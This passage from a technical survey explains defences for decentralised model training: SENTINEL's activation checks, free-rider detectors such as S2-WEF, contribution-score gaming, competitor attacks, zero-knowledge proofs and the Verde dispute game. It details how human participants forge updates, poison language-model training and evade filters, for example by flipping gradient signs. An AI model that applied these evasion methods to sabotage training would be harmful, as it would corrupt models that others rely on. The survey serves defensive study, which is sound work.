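The second family of defences judges an update by its effect on the model's behaviour rather than by its distance, but the evaluator needs suitable test data. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that the participants with the most to gain from collaboration are the least able to recognise a harmful update. For example, a hospital that has never treated a certain disease could learn a lot from other hospitals' updates about it, but has no cases on which to test them.

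Raynal and Troncoso's argument concerns participants who keep their data private. Gauntlet's loss test belongs to the second family, but in a run on public text, a validator could draw test examples from the whole dataset. The coordinator could also hand out the text at random, which would make honest updates more alike. The conflict should therefore be milder in such a run, though rare languages and subjects would still be rare in the test sample. Raynal and Troncoso think the remaining risk may be acceptable in advertising but not in medicine or self-driving cars.

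In a paid network, filters of the first family also fail to stop free-riders who copy honest updates, because the copies pass as easily as the originals.

### Checking a pipeline with SENTINEL

These rules can't protect the messages between pipeline stages. The SENTINEL system, which Dolatabadi and colleagues designed for this problem, compares each message with what the same stage usually sends. It works as follows:

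1. Trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages and pass on every activation and activation gradient.
2. During a warm-up period with only honest workers, each verifier builds up a moving average of the values from its stage.
3. After the warm-up, the verifier measures how far each new message lies from that average, using four distance measures.
4. It flags a message if any of the four distances is unusual compared with recent ones.
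5. It bans a worker after five flags, or immediately if a deviation is about 100 times the threshold. After 100 clean steps in a row, it removes one flag from the worker's record.

The moving average for activations is

mₜ = 0.9 · mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · hₜ

where hₜ is the average of the activations that the stage's workers sent at step t. If the moving average is 2 and the new activations average 3, it rises to 2.1. It can therefore follow gradual changes in the model without jumping when somebody sends a false value. Verifiers also leave flagged messages out of the average. When the researchers compared messages with the current step's average instead, the system still caught every attacker, but most of the workers it accused were honest and the training failed.

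The four distance measures are the average absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling, the share of values with the opposite sign, and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the overall distributions. Each is sensitive to different kinds of tampering. In a test with mixed attacks, runs that used only one measure ended with losses between 3.88 and 10.27, while using all four gave a loss of 3.83.

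The thresholds adapt to the training. For each measure, the verifier looks at the accepted distances from the past 100 steps and finds the quartiles, q₁, q₂ and q₃, which divide them into four equal groups. It flags a new distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

With quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k = 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 0.7 or less and 1.3 or more. It adjusts k to keep the false-alarm rate near a chosen target, such as 1%.

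When a verifier flags a message, it also signals later verifiers not to count anomalies caused by the false values in that batch against their own workers. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their stored moving average so that training can continue.

If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats this as a change in the data or the model and clears the flags. This protects honest workers during a sudden change. A hostile majority could also escape punishment by acting together, but the system is designed on the assumption that no stage has one.

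### Experimental results

The main experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps, of which the first 1,000 were the warm-up. The 128 workers formed 16 stages of eight. At each stage, 25% of the workers were malicious, and a quarter of these attacked at the same time. Honest workers always ran the first layer and the last two. The table gives the final loss on new text from C4, a large collection of web text.

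| Attack | Loss without checking | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Subtle noise in activations | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| Random signs flipped in gradients | 3.93–3.99 | 3.94–3.99 |

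At a loss of 3.82, the model gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 1 in 46. At 11.76, that probability was about 1 in 128,000, so the zeroed activations had made the model useless. SENTINEL took six or seven steps on average to ban the attackers responsible. Dolatabadi and colleagues based the subtle noise on Baruch and colleagues' attack. It was just as easy to catch in activations, but in gradients SENTINEL caught 79% of the attackers who used it, after more than 200 steps on average.

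The filter missed every attacker who flipped the signs of some gradient values. At the resulting loss of 3.99, the typical probability of the correct next piece of text falls to about 1 in 54. In a similar experiment, a clean run with a model twice the size ended at a loss of 3.72. The attacked model still works, but the undetected attackers raised its loss by more than doubling its size might have lowered it.

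Another test used a mixture of attacks, with three malicious workers among the eight at each stage. SENTINEL caught 92% of them, and the loss was 3.83, but about one in six of the workers it accused were honest. False accusations were more common with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, where more than 60% of the accused workers were honest when attackers sent old activations. In a paid network, each false accusation could cost an honest worker its income.

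The largest model had about 4 billion parameters and was trained with 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 for a clean run. The attackers it missed did little harm in the 5,000 steps of the experiment.

In most of these tests, only some of the attackers attacked at the same time. To study collusion, the researchers increased this share, using three malicious and five honest workers at each stage. Detection kept working until about 60% of the malicious workers attacked together. Beyond that, false accusations rose sharply.

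Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested SENTINEL against attackers who knew the method, kept their own moving averages and tried to drift slowly towards a false target. It caught all of them. This is better evidence than a test with attackers who ignore the defence, but it covers only one way of adapting to it. They acknowledge that SENTINEL may not work against every strategy, and they leave backdoors out of scope.

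SENTINEL doesn't check the averaging of weight gradients among workers who hold copies of the same stage, so a project would need robust aggregation to protect that step. The SENTINEL paper combines the method with Krum and, separately, with Bulyan, which selects updates in Krum's manner and then takes a trimmed mean. The final losses were 3.87 and 3.88, compared with 3.84 for a clean run with ordinary averaging. The attackers in this test tampered only with messages between stages, so the test shows that SENTINEL and robust aggregation can run together, but not how well they would stop someone who attacked both the messages and the averaging.

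Checking every computation on a second machine would catch more. In the researchers' comparison, full duplication detected every attack but halved the training speed.

### What the theorem guarantees

Dolatabadi and colleagues support the claim that undetected attackers do limited damage with a theorem. Let τ be the detection threshold, γ the share of malicious workers at a stage, and S a limit on how strongly the distance measure responds to a change in the message. They put the largest deviation that can escape detection at

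ε = τ / [S · (1 + γ)]

and the resulting change in the stage's weight gradient at no more than

ζ = γ · G · ε

G measures how much the rest of the network can amplify the deviation. The average squared length of the gradient over T training steps is then at most

(L₀ − L*) / (aT) + (cζ² + bσ²) / a

L₀ is the initial loss, L* is a value the loss can't fall below, σ² measures the ordinary noise in the gradients, and a, b and c depend on the training settings. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't, so training settles near a point where the loss levels off. A stricter threshold brings it closer to that point.

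How close depends heavily on G. If ten stages follow the attacker's and each can amplify a deviation by a factor of 1.5, together they can amplify it 58-fold. Early stages are usually the most vulnerable, and Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for them as future work.

The derivation also shows only that deviations up to ε can pass, not that larger ones will fail, because S is an upper limit on how strongly the distance responds. For example, if a single value has a moving average of 2, a false 1 is as far away as a correct 3. When the moving average of gradient values is close to zero, flipping their signs hardly changes their distance from it, which would explain why SENTINEL missed those attacks.

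The experiments give better evidence that the damage is limited. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the attacks that SENTINEL tended to miss generally did less harm. This is encouraging, but it doesn't set a limit on the harm an untested attack could do.

The theorem assumes an honest majority at every stage. The main experiments ensured this by placing a fixed number of attackers in each stage. If a quarter of all workers are malicious and the coordinator assigns workers to stages at random, a stage of eight has about an 11% chance of receiving four or more attackers and so lacking an honest majority. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 13 stages open to attackers is about 79%.

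Larger stages make this much less likely. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every one of p stages with d workers each has an honest majority if the total number of malicious workers is no more than

dp/2 − p · √[(d/2) · ln(p/ε)]

Here ε is the acceptable chance of failure. With ε at 5% and 16 stages of eight workers, the size of the network in the main experiments, the result is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. With 100 workers per stage, the network can tolerate 528 malicious workers out of 1,600, or 33%.

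SENTINEL also requires the operator to control part of the network. The operator has to run the verifiers, supply honest workers for the warm-up and protect the first and last layers. Verifiers are fairly cheap because they don't need graphics cards. At the cloud prices that Dolatabadi and colleagues quote, one costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker in a 4-billion-parameter run. They recommend keeping at least one trusted worker at every stage once the warm-up ends, in case the volunteers leave. In their example of a 40-stage network, the operator would run 40 of the 320 workers.

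## Why free-riders and competitors pass the filters

A filter that removes harmful updates still accepts useless ones, and may score them better than honest work. Suppose the two saboteurs in the seven-worker example are instead free-riders who both send 1.0, the previous round's combined update. Krum gives them a perfect score of 0, while the honest workers who sent 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 get worse scores of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.09. The result is still 1.0, so nothing looks wrong, but the coordinator is paying seven workers for a result that draws on only five workers' data.

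### How free-riders imitate training

Most research on free-riding concerns federated learning, in which organisations such as banks or hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Spot checks, in which the coordinator repeats some of the work, would expose workers who don't train. But the coordinator can't run them without the data, so it has to judge the updates by their appearance.

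*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) describes several ways to fake an update. Suppose one model weight was 0.50 in the previous round and is 0.48 now.

| What the free-rider returns | Value it sends | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The received model, unchanged | 0.48 | The update is exactly zero |
| The received model plus random noise | 0.481, for example | The changes have nothing to do with the task |
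| The received model plus the last change | 0.46 | Several free-riders send identical updates |
| The same, plus a little noise | 0.4601, for example | The update still resembles the last change |

Reusing the last change works well because training often moves in a similar direction for many rounds. It takes one subtraction per weight.

Nakamura also separates static free-riders, who never train, from dynamic ones, who train honestly at first and stop later. A dynamic free-rider may plan this from the start, but a company might also stop because its budget shrank or a partner became a rival. Dynamic free-riders are harder to catch if the coordinator judges workers by their whole record, since the early honest rounds hide the later fake ones.

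### Detecting workers who stop training

WEF-defense, an existing detector, requires each worker to send a table with its update. For every weight in the network's second-to-last layer, the table records how many local training steps changed that weight by more than the average. Five steps of real training produce counts anywhere from 0 to 5. A free-rider that invents only the final weights has no intermediate steps to count, so its forged table contains only 0s and 5s. The coordinator adds up each worker's tables over all rounds and looks for totals that differ from the rest.

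Nakamura had 30% of the workers train honestly for two rounds and then stop. On the MNIST digits, the detector's F1 score fell to between 0.17 and 0.41. F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of free-riders caught. A perfect score is 1. Using only the current round's tables helped against most attacks, but the score stayed at about 0.2 against workers who reused the last change.

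Nakamura's own detector, S2-WEF, uses the fact that the coordinator also has the past models and can produce the same forgery:

1. The coordinator computes the table that a free-rider reusing the last change would send.
2. It measures how closely each worker's table matches this forgery and, separately, how far it lies from the other workers' tables.
3. It sorts the workers into two groups using both scores. If the groups aren't clearly separate, it accuses nobody.
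4. Otherwise, it suspects the more unusual group, but accuses its members only if at least half of them exceed the threshold for one of the scores.
5. It leaves the accused workers' updates out of that round's average.

The tests used the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income. One of ten workers stopped training after two rounds. Across five attacks and two ways of dividing the data, S2-WEF averaged an F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings and 0.86 in the other. One of the attacks, which was new, forged every local step in turn to make the table look natural. With unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, WEF-defense never caught this attack, even when the defence used only current tables, while S2-WEF had an F1 score of 0.98.

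The method makes more mistakes in runs without free-riders, where it wrongly accused honest workers about 9% of the time on Adult and 10% on CIFAR-10. If accused workers lost their pay for the round, the average profit of an honest worker who receives 10 tokens and spends 4 on computing would fall from 6 tokens to about 5.

S2-WEF also requires that fewer than half of the workers are free-riders. Nakamura considers this reasonable because free-riders want a good model, which they wouldn't get if most workers stopped training. But someone who joins for tokens may not need the model, and can add false identities until most of the workers are fake.

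A free-rider could also learn what honest participants' tables look like and forge one. Nakamura suggests having the coordinator pick the layer at random, so that a forger would have to prepare tables for many layers and might find it less work to train. A free-rider who gets caught still receives the new model each round, so it loses nothing unless the project adds a penalty, which Nakamura leaves to future work.

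S2-WEF might catch a crude saboteur whose table looks odd, but it does not check whether the table matches the weights. A saboteur could train honestly, then submit the genuine table with poisoned weights. This takes as much computation as honest work, which would deter a free-rider but not a saboteur.

### Measuring the variety in an update

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, estimate how much a worker contributes from the last layer of its update. In an image classifier, this layer has a row of weights for each class. If M is the matrix of changes to these weights, the coordinator computes MMᵀ and scales its eigenvalues to add up to 1. These values, pⱼ, show roughly how the update divides its effort among the classes. The score is their entropy:

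S = −Σ pⱼ · ln pⱼ

With three classes, an update spread evenly across them scores 1.10, and one with 98% in a single class scores 0.11. A worker with varied data should therefore score higher than one with many copies of the same few pictures.

A second version combines the entropy with a measure of how well the update agrees with the combined update. On CIFAR-10, its scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.97 with the accuracy each worker could reach by training alone. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, the correlation was only 0.40.

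Ukaye and colleagues tested the method on free-riders by having one of five workers duplicate a tiny amount of data until its dataset looked as big as the others'. Both versions of the method usually identified this worker in the middle and late stages of training. Early on, they missed it more often and sometimes flagged honest workers, so a free-rider could collect several rounds of pay and leave.

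This free-rider did train. To catch workers who don't, Ukaye and colleagues propose checking the length of the update, which would expose anyone who returns the received model unchanged. Random noise would pass that check and would probably also earn a high entropy score, because random changes favour no particular class. The agreement measure should detect noise but not a reused change, which agrees with the combined update whenever training keeps moving in the same direction.

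Entropy alone can't identify a saboteur. Reversing the sign of every number in M leaves MMᵀ unchanged, so the opposite of an honest update gets the same score as the honest update. The agreement measure would catch this reversal, but it too examines only the last layer, and a saboteur could corrupt the others. Ukaye and colleagues leave the defence against malicious workers to robust aggregation. They also use their scores as weights in the average, so a saboteur with a high score would gain influence over the model.

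### Competitors who spoil only their rivals' models

Unlike free-riders, competitors want to damage other participants' models without damaging their own. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2025) shows how a group can do this when there is no central coordinator and each worker sends its model to all the others and combines what it receives. In the paper's SelfishAttack, group members send one another their real models and send each rival a different false one.

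For each rival i, the group chooses the false models that minimise

‖wᵢ − ŵᵢ‖² − λ · ‖wᵢ − w̃ᵢ‖²

Here ŵᵢ is the rival's model before combining, wᵢ is its model afterwards, and w̃ᵢ is the model it would have got by combining only the honest workers' models. The first term keeps the rival close to its own model, so that it keeps producing updates the group can use. The second pushes it away from what it could have learned from the others, and λ sets the balance. If λ is zero, the group tries to leave the rival with ŵᵢ, as if it had never collaborated.

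Suppose nine companies combine their models by taking the median, and two of them are selfish. For one weight, the rival's own value is 1.0 and the other honest companies send 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8. The honest median is 1.4. With λ = 0.5, the selfish pair want to move the rival to 0.6, but two companies can only move the median to between 1.3 and 1.5. So both send 1.3, and the rival ends up at 1.3. A filter has no basis for rejecting this value, since an honest company sent it too. The damage comes from repeating this for every weight in every round.

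The group behaves honestly until the training losses have almost stopped falling, because it needs its rivals to learn something first. In the main experiments, 6 of 20 workers were selfish. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under eight ways of combining models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Rule used by the honest workers | Selfish workers | Honest workers | Gap in points |
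|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47.5% | 32.6% | 15.0 |
| Median | 54.3% | 42.5% | 11.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.7% | 48.4% | 11.3 |
| Krum | 54.5% | 35.6% | 18.9 |
| FLTrust (trusts models close to the worker's own) | 53.7% | 46.9% | 6.9 |
| FLDetector (excludes workers whose updates don't fit their history) | 55.6% | 43.9% | 11.8 |
| RFA (takes a median of whole models) | 48.4% | 33.3% | 15.1 |
| FLAME (keeps the largest cluster and adds noise) | 52.5% | 42.0% | 10.5 |

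Without an attack, all workers reached 64.4% accuracy with the median. The selfish workers gave up about 10 points of accuracy for a 12-point lead, which makes sense only if they value the lead more than the accuracy. Had the two groups trained separately, the selfish workers would have reached 50.5% and the honest ones 57.8%, so the honest workers would have done much better by excluding the selfish ones. Under plain averaging, the selfish workers were also worse off, because their rivals' models became too poor to learn from.

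Ordinary poisoning gives attackers a much smaller lead because it damages their models too. One such attack produced a gap of only 1.1 points with the median.

Making everyone commit to a model before seeing the others' would hardly help. When the selfish workers used their rivals' models from the previous round instead of the current one, the gap under median aggregation was still 11.8 points. Jia, Fang and Gong suggest using cryptography to force each worker to send the same model to everyone. They expect this to weaken the attack, although the selfish workers could still send all their rivals the same false model.

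### Charging competitors for unusual updates

A central coordinator sends everyone the same combined model, but a competitor can still give itself an advantage by undoing its own sabotage. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study this in a simple game. Companies try to estimate an unknown average by pooling the averages of their own samples, and each company's reward is

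(average squared error of the others) − λ · (its own squared error)

where λ is how much it cares about its own accuracy.

Suppose one of ten companies adds random noise with a typical size of 10 to its report. The pooled average moves by about 1, which adds 1 to the squared error of every company that relies on it. The cheat knows the exact amount of noise and subtracts it, so its own estimate is as good as before. The others can protect themselves by relying more on their own samples, but as long as they give the pooled average any weight, adding more noise brings the cheat more reward. Dorner and colleagues proved that the game has no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise, so the companies learn nothing from one another.

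Limiting the noise each company can add keeps the collaboration useful. If each company's honest report has an average squared error of 1, pooling ten honest reports reduces the error to 0.1. With the typical noise capped at 1, every company adds the maximum in equilibrium, and the pooled error is about 0.18, still much better than working alone. With a cap of 3, the error is about 0.53. Robust aggregation sets a limit of this kind, but competitors still have a reason to add as much noise as it allows.

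To remove that reason, Dorner and colleagues charge each company for the distance between its report mᵢ and the average report m̄, and share the money among the others:

paymentᵢ = C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − (average of C · ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² over the others)

With N companies, honesty is an equilibrium if C is greater than 1/[(N − 1)² − 1], which is 0.0125 for ten companies. If C is 0.02, a company that adds noise of 10 raises its expected payment by 1.6 but its reward by only 1, so it does better to report honestly. When everyone is honest, payments average zero.

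For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues proved that a large enough C makes the noise competitors add as small as the coordinator wants. The proof covers only simple loss functions with a single minimum, so they also tested two neural networks. On FEMNIST, competitors did best by adding almost no noise once C was high enough. Taking the median of the updates, without any payments, made each unit of noise less harmful, but competitors could do just as much damage by adding more.

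The rule works only on people who care about money. The proof assumes that everyone values a unit of money as much as a unit of reward. For a competitor who values money a tenth as much, C has to be ten times as high, and no value of C is high enough to deter someone who doesn't care about money. Such a saboteur pays the charge, and the noise still enters the average because the rule doesn't remove it. In a permissionless network, the saboteur might not pay unless the charge came out of a deposit.

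Dorner and colleagues also describe a version without money, in which the coordinator adds noise to the estimate it returns to anyone whose report was unusual. This deters competitors who need an accurate result, but with ten companies it works only if λ is more than about 0.012. A saboteur who has no use for the result has a λ of zero, and so loses nothing from the noise.

The payment rule might even reward free-riders. The paper's model assumes that every worker starts from an honest gradient and can only add noise to it. But honest workers' gradients vary by chance, so a free-rider who sent a good guess at the average would be closer to the average than they are. If the free-rider guessed the true gradient exactly in a group of ten, its squared distance from the average would be about a tenth of an honest worker's, and the others would owe it money every round.

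Dorner and colleagues warn that honest workers with unusual data could face large charges or decide not to join. They recommend using the rule for firms rather than individuals and keeping C as low as possible. They also warn that a large enough coalition could reduce its charges by moving the average towards its own reports.

### Gaming contribution scores

Paying workers according to how much they improve the model may not stop free-riders, because workers can manipulate the scores that measure their contributions. A common score is the Shapley value, the improvement from adding a worker, averaged over every order in which the workers could join. Suppose an untrained classifier is 10% accurate, either of two workers alone raises this to 60%, and both together raise it to 65%. A worker adds 50 points if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 27.5. Leave-one-out,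 which takes less computation, counts only what the full group would lose without the worker, which is 5 points for each.

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, showed that a worker can raise its score without training by predicting the next combined update:

predicted update = last update + H · (change in the weights)

H estimates how the update changes as the weights move, and the attacker calculates it from the models of the past few rounds. Suppose each round subtracts the update from a single weight. In the first round the weight was 1.00 and the update was 0.25. In the second the weight was 0.75 and the update was 0.20. The update fell by 0.05 while the weight fell by 0.25, so H is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The weight is now 0.55, which is 0.20 lower than in the second round, so the predicted update is 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.16. A free-rider who reused the last update would send 0.20 instead.

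If the predicted correction is suspiciously large, the attacker does real training or uses the last update instead. In one test, a prediction took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for training. Xu and colleagues tried ACE on three image datasets with ten workers and five scoring methods. When workers had different kinds of data, ACE earned higher scores than honest training or simpler attacks, and the final model stayed accurate. None of the six countermeasures, which included versions of Krum and the trimmed mean, was adequate.

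Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) later attacked the more careful scores directly in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They assume that the attacker can see the other workers' updates and the coordinator's test data, so it can train its update on the test itself. On evenly divided Adult data, this raised an approximate Shapley score by 236% on average when the attack continued over several rounds. The attacker can also lower a rival's score with little effect on the model, and needed only 1–3% of the test data to do so. Both attacks need far more access than ACE, which uses only the models the coordinator sends to everyone.

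In networks without a coordinator, workers may report false contribution scores. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) considers workers who add a constant to their own scores or to those of their accomplices. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that scores can also be unreliable without any attack, because both training and the usual methods of approximating the scores involve randomness.

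Robust aggregation can make the scores less informative. Pejo and colleagues had one of five workers train on deliberately false labels. Its share of the approximate Shapley scores was 19.2% with ordinary averaging and 21.0% with Zeno, a filter that keeps the updates that most improve performance on trusted data. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but in both cases the attacker would have earned about a fifth of the money, as much as an honest worker. Pejo and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which had removed most of the harm, so the score no longer reflected it.

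A score based on agreement with the combined update consistently ranked this attacker last. But Xu and colleagues proved that when the coordinator uses a weighted average, ACE can match or beat any honest worker on such a score. The attacker only has to multiply its prediction by a large enough number, which pulls the combined update towards its own.

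## Checking the computation whatever the motive

Filters and contribution scores are based on an update's appearance or its effect on the model, and a worker can fake both. A coordinator can instead check whether the worker did the assigned computation. The task must then specify everything that affects the result, including the starting weights, data, learning rate and random seed, so that only one answer is correct. Any other answer breaks the rules, whether the worker wanted to save electricity or ruin the model.

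Retraining a few randomly chosen stages also checks the computation, but it misses some fakes and relies on the threat of losing pay and deposits to deter them. Cryptographic proofs and dispute games cover every step.

### How a cryptographic proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a worker convince others that it computed something correctly without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the steps that most proofs for neural networks share. The worker first rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. It then commits to the weights and all intermediate values by publishing a short fingerprint of them, so it can't change them later. Finally, it proves that the committed values satisfy the equations.

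Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a worker prove such a sum to a verifier. Suppose the worker claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x, and the worker sends 5x + 3. This gives 3 for x = 0 and 8 for x = 1, which add up to 11 as claimed.

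The verifier now picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 23. The worker has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) is 23, so it sends 7y + 8, which gives 8 when y is 0 and 15 when y is 1. Finally, the verifier picks a random y, say 10, and checks that f(4, 10) is 78.

A worker who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in the first round, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always leaves the worker with another false claim to defend, here 27 instead of 23. Real systems choose x from a range so large that a cheat has practically no chance of going undetected. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

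Functions such as exponentials are awkward to write as equations, so the worker shows that every input-output pair it used for them appears in a public table.

A saboteur who is willing to lose a deposit is no better at forging a proof than a free-rider. The saboteur can still refuse to send one, and the coordinator must then reassign the task. Proofs therefore keep false results out of the model but don't guarantee liveness.

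### What proofs cost

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that proves that complete steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) were computed correctly. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by training small extra matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues measured this system, now called VeriLoRA, and another that proves inference, the running of a finished model. Input lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads.

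| Computation | Time to prove | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | 341-fold |
| The same layer, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 s | 249-fold |
| One LoRA step, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 38 s | 5,000-fold |
| One LoRA step, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11,100-fold |

At the last rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps that normally takes about 23 seconds would need 70 hours of proving. Checking each proof took 40 seconds. A coordinator with the same graphics card and access to the data could repeat the step more than a thousand times in that time, so proofs like this make sense mainly when the coordinator isn't allowed to see the data or the weights. Some other systems produce proofs that take only milliseconds to check, which suits a smart contract.

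Proving is slow partly because graphics cards are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. The worker also has to account for every intermediate value. One LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fits on one card only because the system handles the layers one at a time. A step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needs 56 gigabytes at its peak, more than twice what a consumer card such as the RTX 3090 has.

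Proofs of full training are further from practical use. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier, and say that proving the whole process would take prohibitive amounts of computation for language models. They prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor picks some texts, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. For the main operations in one such test on 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving time doesn't grow with the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover training. A stolen model could therefore pass, and so could one with a backdoor that the auditor's texts didn't trigger.

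The computational overhead of proving inference is falling. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, on a single H100 data-centre card. Its system converts the matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company published neither a separate proving time nor the memory required, so it's hard to calculate a slowdown to compare with those in the table.

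A proof also covers only the statement it was written for. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large model do no more than a much smaller one, run the smaller computation, and still produce a valid proof. A customer who paid for the large model would be cheated. This doesn't work if the coordinator fixes the weights in advance and the proof refers to them, but software can break that link by mistake. In the version of the inference system that Xia and colleagues modified for one experiment, the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim, and a proof still passed after they altered the weights.

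### Finding the first disputed step

Dispute games avoid most of this overhead by requiring extra work only when two parties disagree. A referee with little computing power then finds the first step on which they differ and computes only that step.

Suppose a task starts with the number 5 and applies four functions in turn. Ana computes them correctly and Ben doesn't.

| Step | Function | Ana's result | Ben's result |
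|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Double | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | Subtract 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | Square | 144 | 169 |

Each of them builds a hash tree. They hash their four results, then hash the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally combine those into a single root hash. The root depends on all four results, and each of them publishes it before the dispute starts. The search then runs as follows:

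1. The roots differ, so the referee asks for the two hashes below each root. The left ones match, which means that Ana and Ben agree on steps 1 and 2. The right ones differ.
2. The referee asks for the two hashes below the right-hand one. Those for step 3 already differ, so this is the first disputed step.
3. Ana sends the result of step 2, which is 16. The referee checks it against the hash that both sides agree on, subtracts 4, gets 12 and rejects Ben's claim.

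The referee computed one of the four functions. With about a million functions, the search would take 20 rounds and the referee would still compute only one.

The hash tree also stops a form of sabotage. In earlier versions of the game, the parties committed only to the final result. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) explain in *Dave* that an attacker could then submit the correct answer, 144, and lose on purpose by giving a false result for step 3, so that the referee rejected the correct answer. A published root exposes this because the false result doesn't fit the tree. The root also lets any honest participant defend a correct claim, whoever submitted it.

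### Verde: disputes about training

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. The coordinator gives the same task to at least two workers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the referee looks for the training step where they diverged, then for the operator within that step, such as a matrix multiplication.

Hashing a large model after every step would take too long, so the workers save only occasional checkpoints. In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, the first search narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The workers repeat those 400 with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, then repeat those 20 to find the disputed step. They redo about 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints at each level they would redo about 1%, but the checkpoints for an 8-billion-parameter model would then take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred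 gigabytes.

The workers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operator in the disputed step. If they name different operators, the referee looks up which one the task specifies. If they used different inputs, it checks whose input matches the earlier hashes. The referee has to run an operator itself only if the workers report different outputs for the same input, and running a single operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

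Verde accepts the correct result if at least one worker is honest, whereas a majority vote needs more than half of the workers to be honest. If none is honest, the referee accepts a false result, and colluding workers who send the same false result never start a dispute. When one attacker controls 30% of the available workers and the coordinator picks at random, the attacker controls both workers in a pair 9% of the time and all five workers in a group of five about 0.2% of the time. If the attacker uses false identities to raise its share to 90%, these probabilities rise to 81% and 59%. A Sybil attack can therefore defeat Verde, but it needs a much larger share of identities than it would to win a majority vote.

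### Why the arithmetic has to match exactly

Two results that differ in the last decimal place have completely different hashes. Honest workers' results often differ that slightly, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. If a machine keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, since each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics cards split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different models of card split them differently. In a dispute, the referee would find the first rounding difference and reject a worker who had done nothing wrong.

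Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operators that add numbers in the same order on every card. In a matrix multiplication, the card can still compute different entries in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. This makes RepOps slower than the usual software. The right-hand column below compares the computing needed for two workers to do the task with RepOps against that needed for one ordinary run on the same card.

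| Task | Card | Extra time with RepOps | Total cost with two workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Training Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 9.5 times |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2 times |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5 times |

This takes a lot of computation, but for LoRA it still takes less than a thousandth as much as the proofs that Xia and colleagues measured. The comparison slightly overstates RepOps' advantage, because RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and much training now uses 16-bit ones, which are faster. RepOps also guarantees matching results only when each worker uses a single card. Large models need many cards, and Arun and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also leave to future work a referee that can run as a smart contract on Ethereum, which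 has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

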